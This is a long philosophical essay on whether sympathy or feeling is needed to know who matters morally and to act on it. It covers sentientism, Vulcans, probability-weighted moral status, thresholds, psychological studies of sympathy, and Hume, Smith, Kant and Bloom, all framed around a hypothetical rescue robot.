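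A defender of sentience can accept that the amount of feeling does not determine how much a person matters and still hold that a person must have some feeling to matter. Small physical differences can have large moral consequences, as when a patient who is barely alive dies. So the argument challenges the sentience criterion but does not refute it, and much still depends on whether one shares Chalmers's intuition about the drive.

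The philosopher Declan Smithies does not share it. He thinks a being without affect has no good reasons for anything it does, and he supports this with an example from Warren Quinn. A man turns on every radio he finds switched off. He does not enjoy doing this, want to hear the news or think any good will come of it. His disposition explains his behaviour but does not make it sensible. Smithies says the man lacks the right feelings about radios. Chalmers replies that Vulcans are not much like this man, since they act on judgements that their goals are worthwhile.

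Roelofs, who wants to build morality from systematised empathy, revised the sentience criterion in response to the Vulcans. His view, motivational sentientism, bases moral status on motivating consciousness, meaning conscious states that give their subject reasons to act. Pain is one such state, and a Vulcan's conscious judgement that her research is worth finishing may be another. The view excludes a creature Smithies imagines, a blob on the ocean floor that experiences only occasional brightness. Chalmers finds this view much more plausible than the original criterion but suspects it is still too narrow. It might exclude a pure thinker who contemplated mathematics without being motivated to do anything, although he concedes that such a thinker may at least want to go on thinking.

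In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues instead that Vulcans matter because they are autonomous, and that consciousness alone could not explain why they matter. He imagines an animal fixed to the sea bed that hears one low, muffled tone all its life, and doubts that it would matter much more than the unconscious organism growing beside it.

Mogensen's main example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, forms reasonably accurate judgements about what is worthwhile and acts on them, but she has no affect. Mogensen argues that nothing can benefit or harm her, because what is good for someone has to resonate with them, and nothing resonates with Artemis. He argues that people could still wrong her, because many of our duties to one another protect choices rather than welfare. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even for the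 sake of her health, and it is just as wrong if she avoids meat for moral reasons rather than for her own benefit. If interfering with someone's choices can be wrong apart from any harm to them, it can be wrong to interfere with Artemis's choices. Mogensen also thinks it would be wrong to kill beings like her to give a hamster a treat.

Mogensen thinks that duties to help people depend heavily on their welfare, but duties not to interfere with them need not. A stranger who needs money for food has some claim on us, but one who wants money to give to a church does not, even if the church matters more to them than eating. So if the companion robot in the valley were like Artemis, the rescuer might, oddly, be forbidden to dismantle it for parts and yet have little duty to give it a seat.

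If Vulcans matter, we could not learn this through sympathy in the older sense. The volunteer on the bank can share the child's fear, but a Vulcan in the same water would have no fear for her to share. She could still be concerned for the Vulcan, but her concern would have to come from a belief about what Vulcans are and why they matter.

### Calculating with uncertain minds

Even with the right criterion, a robot may be unable to identify what meets it. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) compares three policies for cases where nobody is sure whether something is sentient. People could treat it as non-sentient, treat it as sentient, or multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. He finds the first the least plausible. The third is the easiest to program and seems to require no sympathy.

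Suppose the robot applies it to everything in the valley, using the invented numbers below. Each thing's possible welfare is expressed as a fraction of the child's, and the total is the probability of sentience times the possible welfare times the number of such things.

| Candidate | Probability of sentience | Possible welfare | Number | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
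| Dog | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Shrimp | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Companion robot | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Trees | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Mist droplets | 1 in 10 million | 1 ten-millionth | 1 million billion | 10 |
| Rocks, down to grains of gravel | 1 in 1 million | 1 millionth | 1 million billion | 1,000 |

The rocks have by far the largest combined weight, even though the robot treats it as almost certain that they feel nothing. This does not affect the last seat, because a single rock has a weight of one trillionth and the child has a weight of one, but it matters when a choice affects all the rocks together. Suppose the robot can either fetch the child or open a sluice to stop the flood from grinding up the gravel, which would destroy whatever welfare each piece could have. By this calculation, the robot should open the sluice and let the child drown.

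So a reasoner could put rocks before people without being indifferent to suffering or unable to tell the two apart. The robot in this example cares only about sentience and distinguishes rocks from children almost perfectly. A very compassionate person who used the same numbers and formula would get the same total.

People have seriously made similar calculations for insects. Reducing Suffering's *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience* starts with a 40 per cent chance that insects are sentient and a 50 per cent chance that each should count at least a tenth as much as a human. Multiplying these gives each insect at least a fiftieth of a human's moral weight, and with about a billion billion insects alive, they outweigh humanity by roughly a million to one. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) suppose much less, a 10 per cent chance that insects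 have a millionth of human sentience. They imagine a citizens' panel representing each species in proportion, which would have about a hundred representatives for insects to every one for humans.

Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?* extends the reasoning about insects to the basic operations of physics, which are so numerous that their total value might dominate even if each had only an extremely tiny value. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, calls such a result "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle about a mugger who promises larger and larger rewards for handing over your money. If the promised reward grows faster than your doubts about the mugger, the expected value of paying eventually becomes positive. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory, though they may often avoid it in practice because nobody knows how to improve a microbe's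 life. The robot could say the same about gravel. But if it has even a slight idea of what would be good for gravel, this reply is weaker, because the huge number of pieces may still determine what it should do.

### A threshold and what it costs

Sebo and Long discuss a simple way to stop this, which they call a low threshold view: people may ignore a risk if its probability is small enough. For the sake of argument, they set the threshold at one in a thousand, so anything with at least that chance of being conscious gets some consideration. They chose this figure to favour sceptics about AI, and think something like one in ten thousand would be more plausible. They treat consciousness as a stand-in for moral standing, while the probabilities in the table are for sentience.

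With the threshold at one in a thousand, the rocks, the mist and the trees drop out of the table, and the child comes first again, followed by the dog, the shrimp and the companion robot. Lowering it to one in ten thousand brings back the trees, but they weigh too little to change the order at the top. Sebo and Long report that philosophers generally put the threshold between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. At the lowest of these thresholds, the gravel returns and outweighs the child by a thousand to one. The robot's decision about the sluice therefore depends on which threshold it uses, and it cannot determine the right one from anything in the valley.

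A threshold also makes small differences in evidence matter too much. If the robot thinks there is a 0.09 per cent chance that trees are sentient, it can fell a forest without considering them, but if a new experiment raises the figure to 0.11 per cent, it has to consider every tree.

A risk just below the threshold can also be serious. If trees are sentient, probably most of them are, so the robot would be ignoring a small chance that people are harming enormous numbers of sentient beings. People do not usually ignore risks of that size when the stakes are high. Sebo and Long themselves say that we would want to know if a particle accelerator had a one in ten thousand chance of killing everybody, yet a threshold of 0.1 per cent would let us disregard that risk.

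Small risks also add up. Suppose a company makes a thousand kinds of companion robot, each with an independent 0.09 per cent chance of being sentient. Each kind falls below the threshold, but the chance that at least one is sentient is about 59 per cent. To avoid this result, the company would have to apply the threshold to its whole range of products, and then it would need a principle for deciding which risks to group together.

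A threshold is not the only way to keep rocks from dominating. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, describes a view on which no amount of "micro-discomfort" in electrons or bacteria could be worse than one instance of extreme suffering. On this view, the gravel could not outweigh the child. But the view needs its own boundary between extreme suffering and merely bad suffering, and people will disagree about where to draw it.

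Leaving the threshold out also has drawbacks. Sebo and Long acknowledge that treating objects as subjects could lead people to sacrifice real interests for imaginary ones, though they suspect that treating subjects as objects is usually worse. Replying to similar claims, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that a call for caution does not settle which error to guard against. If a runaway trolley will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour, it is not obvious which choice is cautious. The robot at the sluice has the same problem, because protecting the gravel would endanger the child.

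### Choosing a criterion without feeling

A rationalist can point out that this argument hardly mentioned anyone's feelings. Species membership looked arbitrary because nobody could explain why having a particular set of genes should matter morally. Strict rational agency failed as a criterion because it excluded infants. Plumwood's criterion seemed weak because it redescribed facts about mountains that everyone already knew. A reasoner without feelings could follow each step, check it for mistakes and perhaps find a better objection.

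The sentimentalist will ask why excluding infants counts as a failure. The objection works only on someone who already thinks that infants matter, and a perfectly consistent reasoner could accept the rational-agency criterion and leave the baby in the water. At points like this, philosophers often use words that sound like expressions of feeling. Chalmers and Mogensen call it monstrous to kill Vulcans for trivial benefits. Andrews describes a scene from one of the *Alien* films in which a pilot is torn in half. Viewers are horrified until they see wires instead of tissue and realise that the pilot is an android that is not suffering and does not mind. They then lose moral interest in it, and Andrews treats this change as evidence about what matters. Even Kant, in a lecture that Chalmers quotes, suggests that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would understand everything and be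 moved by nothing, so that "everything would be the same to them".

In that remark, Kant was describing what would move such beings, not what they could judge, though it resembles the worry about a reasoner who cares equally about people, rocks and clouds. The rationalist can also deny that the starting points of moral argument are feelings. Perhaps it seems true that infants matter, much as it seems true that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. Chalmers thinks that beliefs about value are no worse off than beliefs about mathematics, which also need starting points. Mogensen lists this kind of intuition as a possible source of justification, along with perception and testimony, and does not think that any of them has to involve affect.

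Chalmers's Vulcans cannot settle this dispute. He describes them as judging that some goals are important, so a Vulcan could presumably judge that infants are important too. A sentimentalist will say that Chalmers has assumed the answer, because a being with no affect could only imitate judging.

The sentimentalist's answer fits the way people talk when they run out of arguments, and human beings may well arrive at their starting points through feeling. Even then, not every reasoner would have to, since an unfeeling one could borrow its starting points from people who feel them. But people's starting points differ, and feeling does not always resolve the differences. Andrews admits in a note that he and Plumwood have reached an impasse, because they disagree about the intuitions that would have to settle their dispute and he sees no other way to settle it.

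## How accurately human sympathy picks out those who matter

Sympathy could be a good way of finding out who matters even if it is not the only way. Testing this means comparing what people feel sympathy for with what matters, which is difficult when people disagree about whether trees and shrimps matter. But nearly everyone agrees that a triangle on a screen has no welfare, and that a stranger on the other side of the world can suffer as much as a neighbour. Cases like these can show whether sympathy goes wrong without settling the disputed ones.

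### Clouds, stones and the dead

Hume wrote in *The Natural History of Religion* (1757) that all human beings tend to think of other things as like themselves. "We find human faces in the moon, armies in the clouds", he wrote, and unless experience and reflection correct us, we ascribe malice or good will to whatever hurts or pleases us. He wanted to explain why early religions had so many gods. People whose lives depended on storms and harvests did not know what caused them, so they imagined that someone did. Hume thought philosophers had the same weakness, since they had claimed that matter has a horror of a vacuum.

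Hume observed that people, who have plenty of sympathy, see armies in clouds. This is a version of the mistake usually feared from a reasoner without sympathy, which is that it would treat clouds like people. Hume's theory of sympathy suggests why people might also feel for a cloud, because it holds that we share feelings most easily with whatever we think resembles us. Still, someone can see an army in a cloud without wanting to protect the cloud. Hume noted that readers need not believe poets who give feelings to rivers and mountains, although some people did come to believe in river gods.

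Smith noticed something similar about anger. "We are angry, for a moment, even at the stone that hurts us", he wrote, and a child will beat it and a dog bark at it. We correct this with the least reflection, because we realise that something without feeling is not a proper object of revenge. He thought the feeling lasts longer when the harm is great. If a tool had accidentally killed a friend, we would enjoy burning it, and might think ourselves a little inhuman if we did not. Gratitude works the same way. A sailor who escaped a shipwreck on a plank would seem unnatural if he put it on the fire as soon as he got ashore.

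Pity for the dead is a form of sympathy, unlike anger and gratitude. Smith thought this pity rests on an "illusion of the imagination", though a useful one, because the illusion also makes people dread death, and that dread restrains them from injustice. He also thought sympathy could exaggerate the suffering of someone who does feel. A mother who hears her sick baby moaning adds her own fears for the future to its helplessness, whereas the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. Smith was too confident that this discomfort "can never be great", but he was right that the baby does not share its mother's fears.

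### Triangles, robots and chatbots

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living things, usually people, and many saw the larger triangle as a bully. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, relied on this habit of seeing shapes as living things when they used clusters of moving dots to represent social groups.

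The triangles had no faces or voices, so movement alone can lead people to describe a shape as though it had a mind. But the students could describe the triangles this way without believing that they could suffer. Talking about bullies may have been the easiest way to describe the film. The students also did not have to give anything up for the smaller triangle.

In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues came closer to the situation in the valley. Their volunteers did some tasks with a small humanoid robot and could then switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no plea. The researchers had scripted the plea, so it was no evidence of what the robot felt, if it felt anything. Some of the 13 left the robot on because they felt sorry for it, but others said that it had asked them not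 to switch it off, or that they were afraid of making a mistake.

Chatbots are a harder test because people disagree about whether they have experiences. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents, who rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a 100-point scale. A third gave it the lowest score, which meant it clearly had no experiences. The other two-thirds allowed at least some possibility that it did, but they include anyone who gave it only a few points to be on the safe side. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give it higher scores.

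Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked members of the US public and AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024 and by 2034. The public's median estimates were 5 per cent and 30 per cent, and the researchers' were 1 per cent and 25 per cent.

These surveys asked what people believe, not what they feel. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) cite both surveys in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* and add that some people readily fall in love with AI companions, while others find them revolting or feel nothing. Nobody can say which reaction fits without knowing whether the companions have experiences. But when people's reactions to the same product differ this much, they cannot all be a good guide to what it is.

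### Crowds, rivals and shrimps

Sympathy also misses beings that clearly can suffer. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave participants five dollars and a chance to donate some of it to a charity for hungry people in Africa. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Learning that millions of others were hungry should not have made Rokia's hunger matter less, but participants who learned this gave less to help her.

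Concern also weakens outside a person's own group. *The developmental origins of moral concern* summarises the usual pattern in adults, who place family and friends at the centre of their concern, out-groups further away, and animals and nature at the edge. This pattern need not involve a mistake about who matters, because a father can know that other people's children matter as much as his own and still think he owes more to his own.

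That excuse works less well for football, because there is no reason to think that supporting a rival team makes a person feel less pain. In 2010 Grit Hein and colleagues had fans watch strangers receive painful shocks, some of whom supported the same team and some a rival. When the victim supported their own team, the fans showed more activity in a brain area associated with both feeling pain and seeing others in pain, and they were more willing to take on some of that person's shocks.

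Villains are an even clearer case. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that adults tend to give them no moral recognition, though people presumably know that a murderer can feel pain. If sentience is what matters, he matters too, whatever he deserves, but anger or disgust seems to have shut off the concern his pain would otherwise attract.

People's feelings about animals depend heavily on looks. Schwitzgebel and Sebo observe that we extend more concern by default to animals with large bodies, large eyes, fur and symmetrical features, and that people attribute less moral status to pigs and cows than to cats and dogs, and even less to crabs and shrimps. People also misread animals they like. For example, some flat-faced dogs struggle to breathe, and their owners find the noise cute.

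In 2019 Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs from a set of 52 species. They asked people which of the two had feelings they could understand better, or which they would save from death. On the whole, people chose the species more closely related to humans. Some of this preference may be justified, because there is much better evidence that chimpanzees can suffer than that ticks can. But relatedness does not explain why people feel more for dogs than for pigs, since both are equally distant relatives of humans.

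### How far people say their concern reaches

Psychologists have also asked people directly how far their moral concern extends. To find out whether American liberals and conservatives differ in this, Waytz and colleagues showed 131 US residents a diagram of 16 concentric rings. The innermost ring stood for immediate family, and the ninth for all people on all continents. The next five were for mammals, other vertebrates, the remaining animals, alien lifeforms and plants. The fifteenth was for all natural things in the universe, "including inert entities such as rocks", and the last was for all things in existence.

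In one task, each person divided 100 "moral units" among the rings. More conservative people gave more of their units to humans, with a correlation of 0.32, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a separate task, people clicked on the ring that marked the limit of their concern. Liberals' clicks were further out on heatmaps of the responses.

The heatmaps became a meme, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that right-wing commentators and even the US Department of Homeland Security used them to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families. The instructions, which *moral circles* (2024) reproduces in a reanalysis of the data, rule this reading out. Choosing a ring also meant choosing every ring inside it, so people who chose the ring containing rocks had included their families too. The original caption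 probably encouraged the mistake by describing the heatmaps as showing "highest moral allocation".

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, using three US datasets: a representative sample of 1,000 people, 3,201 people from earlier online studies and 899 new participants. People rated each kind of being separately, from 0 for outside their moral boundary to 3 for their inner circle, so they could rank strangers above relatives. Liberals and conservatives alike put those closest to them first. In the representative sample, people who cared more about out-groups also tended to care more about their relatives. When the new participants had to divide 100 points, liberals gave somewhat more to distant beings than conservatives did, and therefore less to close ones, but they still put those close to them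 first. Dolan reports that politics often explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in concern for distant beings.

The original diagram is also poorly suited to testing whether sympathy picks out the right things, because no ring contains all the beings that can feel and nothing else. An octopus is not a vertebrate, so anyone who wanted to include octopuses had to choose a ring that also covered amoebae, and anyone who wanted to include the companion robot had to include rocks as well.

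Waytz and colleagues also asked about concern with right and wrong, which a person may have without feeling anything. Someone could choose the outermost ring because of a theory like Plumwood's and feel nothing for gravel. A person who stopped at the ninth ring could still weep over an injured pigeon. The units are also hard to interpret. When the researchers repeated the allocation task with 263 people and let them allocate as many units as they liked, the totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³. *Moral circles* also points out that it is unclear whether people have no concern for things beyond their chosen ring or just much less.

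### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that empathy is a poor moral guide. In *Against Empathy*, an essay that shares its title with Prinz's, Bloom (2014) specifies that he means affective empathy. In Guernica's interview *The Trouble with Empathy*, he said that empathy makes people care more about one little girl stuck in a well than about climate change, and that the story of one person's suffering can lead a country into a war that kills millions. Another of his examples, mentioned in The American Scholar's review of his 2016 book, is that well-wishers sent the survivors of the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting gifts worth millions of dollars.

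Bloom writes that "Empathy is a spotlight focusing on certain people in the here and now" (quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of the book). The comparison fits much of the evidence. People focused on Rokia until the statistics drew their attention away from her, and they never focused on the millions of other hungry people.

Bloom recommends compassion, which he defines as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others" (quoted in *The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine). This is close to sympathy in the sense of concern, so someone could accept his whole case and still believe that morality needs sympathy.

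One reply to Bloom, made by the Stanford Social Innovation Review's reviewer, is that he blames empathy for too much. Concern may be just as selective. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues had people listen to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for help from a charity. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to listen objectively did so, compared with about three-quarters of those asked to imagine how Sheri felt. The feelings Batson had in mind were compassion and tenderness towards her, rather than a share in her pain. If these feelings can lead people to put Sheri ahead of children in greater need, replacing empathy with compassion will not solve the problem.

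Bloom can answer that he means a more distanced compassion, controlled by reason. But then much of the improvement comes from the reasoning, and empathy might improve as much if reason controlled it too. In *Empathy, Anger and the Richness of Life* (2017), Schwitzgebel observes that Bloom's case is mainly practical, and less absolute than his slogans suggest. That case depends on what people would do without empathy. Someone who stopped feeling for the girl in the well might turn their attention to climate change, or might do nothing.

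### Correcting sympathy

Hume and Smith both knew that sympathy favours whoever is close, and each described a way to correct for this. In the *Treatise*, Hume pointed out that a diligent servant may inspire more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus, the Roman statesman who helped to kill Julius Caesar. The master does not conclude that the servant has the better character, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if the two were equally close to him. Hume thought that if people judged character only from their own position, they could never agree with each other or even keep to their own opinions. They therefore judge from a general point of view, considering how a person's character affects those who have dealings with him.

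Smith's version of the correction is the impartial spectator, an imaginary onlooker who is well informed and has no stake in the matter. He compared it to the way we correct our eyesight for distance. From his desk, a landscape of woods and distant mountains seemed no larger than his small window, and he could judge its true size only by imagining himself somewhere else. Our own interests likewise look large to us because we see them from close up. Smith imagined a humane man in Europe hearing that an earthquake has swallowed the whole of China. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps consider the effects on trade, and then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day.

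Yet Smith was sure that this man would be horrified by the idea of sacrificing a hundred million people to save his finger. The man's pity was too weak to keep him awake, so it cannot be what stops him. Smith called what does stop him "reason, principle, conscience", which sounds like rationalism, but a few lines later he called it a stronger love and "a more powerful affection", the love of what is honourable and noble. He also held that we approve of our own conduct by sympathising with the spectator's approval. So for Smith, correcting our sympathy involves reasoning about which viewpoint to take, but the verdict and the motive are still felt.

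Hume's account is mixed too. He wrote that experience teaches us a way "of correcting our sentiments, or at least, of correcting our language". A master whose affections do not change still likes his servant more than Brutus, but says that Brutus was the better man. Hume could reply that this verdict expresses a weaker, calmer feeling than the master's affection for his servant, since he thought that what people call reason, when it opposes a passion, is a calm passion that takes a longer view. A rationalist will think that this makes the theory too easy to defend, because whenever a person judges against their feelings, Hume can suppose a quieter feeling that agrees with the judgement.

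An unfeeling reasoner could make some of these corrections. We stop being angry with the stone because we know that it has no feeling, and the rescue robot could know that too. It could also follow a rule to ignore how far away someone is or whose side they are on. Worry about its own finger or loyalty to a team would not bias it, although its builders might have given it their own biases. It would still need a reason to treat distance as irrelevant, and the sentimentalist will say that human beings have one only because they care about people.

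The corrections also leave the boundary of moral concern mostly where it was. Smith's spectator can enter into the feelings of people in China because it knows that they have feelings. To do the same for a shrimp, it would first need a view about whether shrimps have feelings, and imagining a fairer onlooker does not provide one. Smith also did not want people to feel equally for everyone. He thought constant grief for distant strangers absurd, partly because it would do them no good and partly because he reckoned, without giving evidence, that twenty people are doing tolerably well for every one in pain or misery.

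### Designing machines to fit people's feelings

Another approach is to change what people respond to. Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that designers make artificial systems evoke emotional reactions that fit the systems' real capacities and moral status. If a companion robot is only a clever tool, its makers should not give it a face and voice that lead a parent to buy luxury features for it instead of paying for a child's emergency dental care.

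Schwitzgebel and Sebo also consider the opposite mistake, feeling too little sympathy for a being that matters. Suppose a company builds a system with a full human range of joys, fears and plans, and houses it in a plain box. The system longs to live, but it can only display a warning that deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks, and ask the user to type Y to confirm or N to cancel. Few people would kill a pleading child for a raise from $100,000 to $110,000 a year. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suspect that many more might type Y for the same raise, even if they knew that the box was a person.

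People could also feel the wrong emotion. A company might train sentient office assistants to express delight at working 168 hours a week even though they want time off, and users would be glad for systems that were miserable. An animal's behaviour has at least some natural connection to what it feels, but a manufacturer can choose an AI system's expressions to suit its customers.

The proposal needs some limits, because a company could also make people's feelings fit a machine by changing the machine. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a violent video game whose characters feel nothing but seem to suffer when players hit them. Making the characters really suffer would make the players' reactions accurate, but it would be terrible.

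A more basic difficulty is that designers would need to know a system's moral status before they could match people's feelings to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection. It also describes Schwitzgebel's earlier proposal that developers should, as far as possible, avoid building systems whose status is radically unclear. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that where experts disagree about a system's status, its design should convey the uncertainty. A chatbot could explain why nobody is sure whether it has experiences, and a system that probably has goals but probably has no feelings could look purposeful but never hurt.

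Schwitzgebel and Sebo also worry about catering to bias. If designers give sentient machines big eyes so that people will care about them, people may become even more convinced that only things with big eyes matter. They compare this to a society that despises left-handed people and solves the problem by making them pretend to be right-handed. Because such prejudices can take years to change, Schwitzgebel and Sebo would accept some use of big eyes in the short term. In the long run, they think people should learn to care about sentient machines that look like plain boxes.

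## Whether anyone can be moved to act morally without feeling

Suppose the rescue robot has correctly ranked the child first and the dog second, and has given the rock no priority. It still has to act on that ranking. People who think that action requires feeling expect a machine without feeling to do nothing. Hume gave the best-known argument for their view, although he meant it to support a broader conclusion.

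### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, argued as follows:

1. Morality influences what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone never does.
3. So moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

His evidence that morality influences people was common experience. People hold back from some actions because they think them unjust, and do others because they feel obliged to. If morality had no such influence, he thought, there would be no point in teaching it.

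He had already defended the claim about reason in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*. He argued that we reason in two ways, by comparing ideas, as in mathematics, and by working out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much will pay his debt, and the arithmetic alone would not move him to act. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another cannot move us if we are indifferent to both. The robot may know that the child will drown unless the boat arrives by noon, but on Hume's view this knowledge can move it only if it already wants the child to live.

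Hume also argued that reason cannot oppose a passion. A belief represents how things are, so it can be false. Anger, he thought, no more represents anything than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Reason can therefore correct a desire only by correcting a belief behind it, as when someone stops wanting a fruit on learning that it tastes bad. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's finger. If Smith's humane European had traded a hundred million lives for his finger, Hume would have thought him a monster but would not have faulted his reasoning.

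Hume's comparison of anger with thirst is doubtful, since people are usually angry with someone for something, and they can be wrong about whether that person did it. But Hume can say the mistake lies in a belief that comes with the anger.

The claim that morality influences action faces a more serious difficulty, because beliefs about medicine influence action too. Someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection will probably take it, because she wants to get well, yet nobody infers that medical knowledge does not come from reason. Moral beliefs may also come from reason if they move people only with the help of an existing desire. Hume's argument therefore works only if moral judgements can move people without such a desire. His evidence does not show that they can, because children who learn moral rules usually also want their parents' approval.

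Hume's conclusion is about how people tell right from wrong, but whether the robot can leave the bank depends only on his claim about reason.

### Whether reason can produce a desire

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu divides the modern Humean view into two claims. The first is that action requires only two mental states, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire.

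Many of Hume's opponents can accept that every action needs a desire. May (2012) points out in *Moral judgment and motivation* that neuroscientists could show that desires precede all normal action without settling the dispute, because those desires might follow from moral beliefs. The disagreement is about whether the volunteer on the bank could start with only the belief that she ought to help and come to want to help by thinking about it.

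Humeans often reply that beliefs and desires work in opposite directions. If the volunteer believes that the child is safe and then sees otherwise, she should give up the belief. If she wants the child to be safe and sees that the child is not, she keeps the desire and tries to make the child safe. A single mental state apparently could not do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives Margaret Little's answer that one state could do both if it concerned two propositions. The volunteer might believe that the child's safety ought to be promoted and, in the same state of mind, desire that the child be safe. This answer shows that such a state is possible, but not that anyone has been in one.

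Experience does not settle the matter either. People who resist a temptation often say they did so because it was right, without mentioning any desire. Russ Shafer-Landau, who thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, gives the example of a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, finds the work dreary, and discovers over a summer that she loves carpentry. He thinks she went to law school because of a false belief about her desires. A Humean can say that she wanted to please her parents or earn a lawyer's salary.

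Humeans can always find a desire like this, which makes their view hard to refute. But if they count anything that moves a person to act as a desire, we cannot conclude that action needs feeling just because it needs desire.

### Kant's unsympathetic helper

Kant thought that reason could move people directly. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he imagined a man who enjoys helping others until his own grief extinguishes all his sympathy. The man is still able to help, but other people's distress no longer touches him. He then "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and helps because it is his duty. Kant held that only now does the man's action have real moral worth. Kant also imagined a man who is cold by temperament, perhaps because he bears his own troubles patiently and expects others to do the same. This man too can help from duty, and Kant thought that this gives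 him a higher worth than a kind nature would.

Kant said that helping out of sympathy is amiable and deserves praise and encouragement, so the passage does not recommend coldness, though it can sound that way. He objected that sympathy leads to the right action only by luck. He compared several motives for doing the right thing, including that of a shopkeeper who charges a child the same fair price as everyone else because fixed prices are good for trade, rather than out of honesty.

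Kant's example of the grieving man is a convincing case against the need for sympathy. Plenty of people have driven a friend to hospital while too tired or miserable to feel anything for the friend. The example is much less useful against the need for feeling in general, since the man is full of grief and might also be ashamed to stay at home. Hume would say that a calm passion moved him. Kant can stipulate that no passion did, but then the example illustrates his theory without giving a Humean any reason to believe it.

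Kant also gave his helper a feeling, which he called respect for the moral law. He expected critics to accuse him of hiding behind an obscure emotion, and answered them in a footnote. Ordinary feelings, he wrote, come from things that affect us and amount to inclination or fear, but reason produces respect through a person's awareness that a law binds him. According to an editor's note in the translation, Kant later listed four feelings that reason produces directly and that can motivate moral action: moral feeling, conscience, love of human beings and respect. But he did not think people use such feelings to find out what is right. *Kant on moral feeling and respect* quotes his denial that moral feeling can be "the standard of our moral judging".

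Scholars disagree about whether respect makes feeling necessary after all. Some think recognising the law is enough to move the man and respect is only how this feels to him, so he would still help if he lost the feeling. The footnote supports them, since Kant described respect there as the law's effect on a person and identified it with the consciousness of being subject to the law. Others think a thought can move a human being to act only by producing a feeling, so without respect the man would not help. On their reading, Kant agreed with Hume that a feeling comes just before the action but thought, unlike Hume, that reason could produce that feeling.

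Even if they are right, Kant's theory makes feeling necessary only for beings like us. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he explained that respect presupposes sensibility (roughly, the capacity to be affected through sense and feeling). Respect helps the moral law prevail by countering the claims of self-love. He therefore denied that respect could exist in a supreme being, or in "any being free from all sensibility", which would have no self-love to counter. This is hard to reconcile with his lecture remark that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would be moved by nothing. It also does little to show that a robot could act morally without feeling, because a machine can lack both self-love and the reason that would take its place.

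### Wanting with and without feeling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea, to show how theories of desire differ. She will usually make some if nothing stops her. She will also feel an urge for it, enjoy the thought of it, and find her mind returning to it. Each theory treats some of these effects as essential to desire and the others as merely tending to accompany it.

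According to the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Michael Smith defended this view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes a similar account as one that characterises desire "by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling".

Galen Strawson prefers a theory based on pleasure, on which wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleased when it seems true and displeased when it seems false. He argues that a creature that could never act would still have desires if some things would please it and others would distress it. Timothy Schroeder proposes a third theory, on which a desire is a mechanism that uses the thought of something as a reward in learning. A creature could have such desires even if it could neither move nor feel.

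The action-based theory of desire has trouble with some cases. Dennis Stampe describes a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose belief makes her serve that way. She is disposed to double-fault but does not want to. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing the action, and her belief does not have that function. People can also wish that they had never been born, though nothing they do could bring that about. Defenders of the theory may call this a wish rather than a desire. Neither reply appeals to pleasure, so these cases give little support to the view that desires have to be felt.

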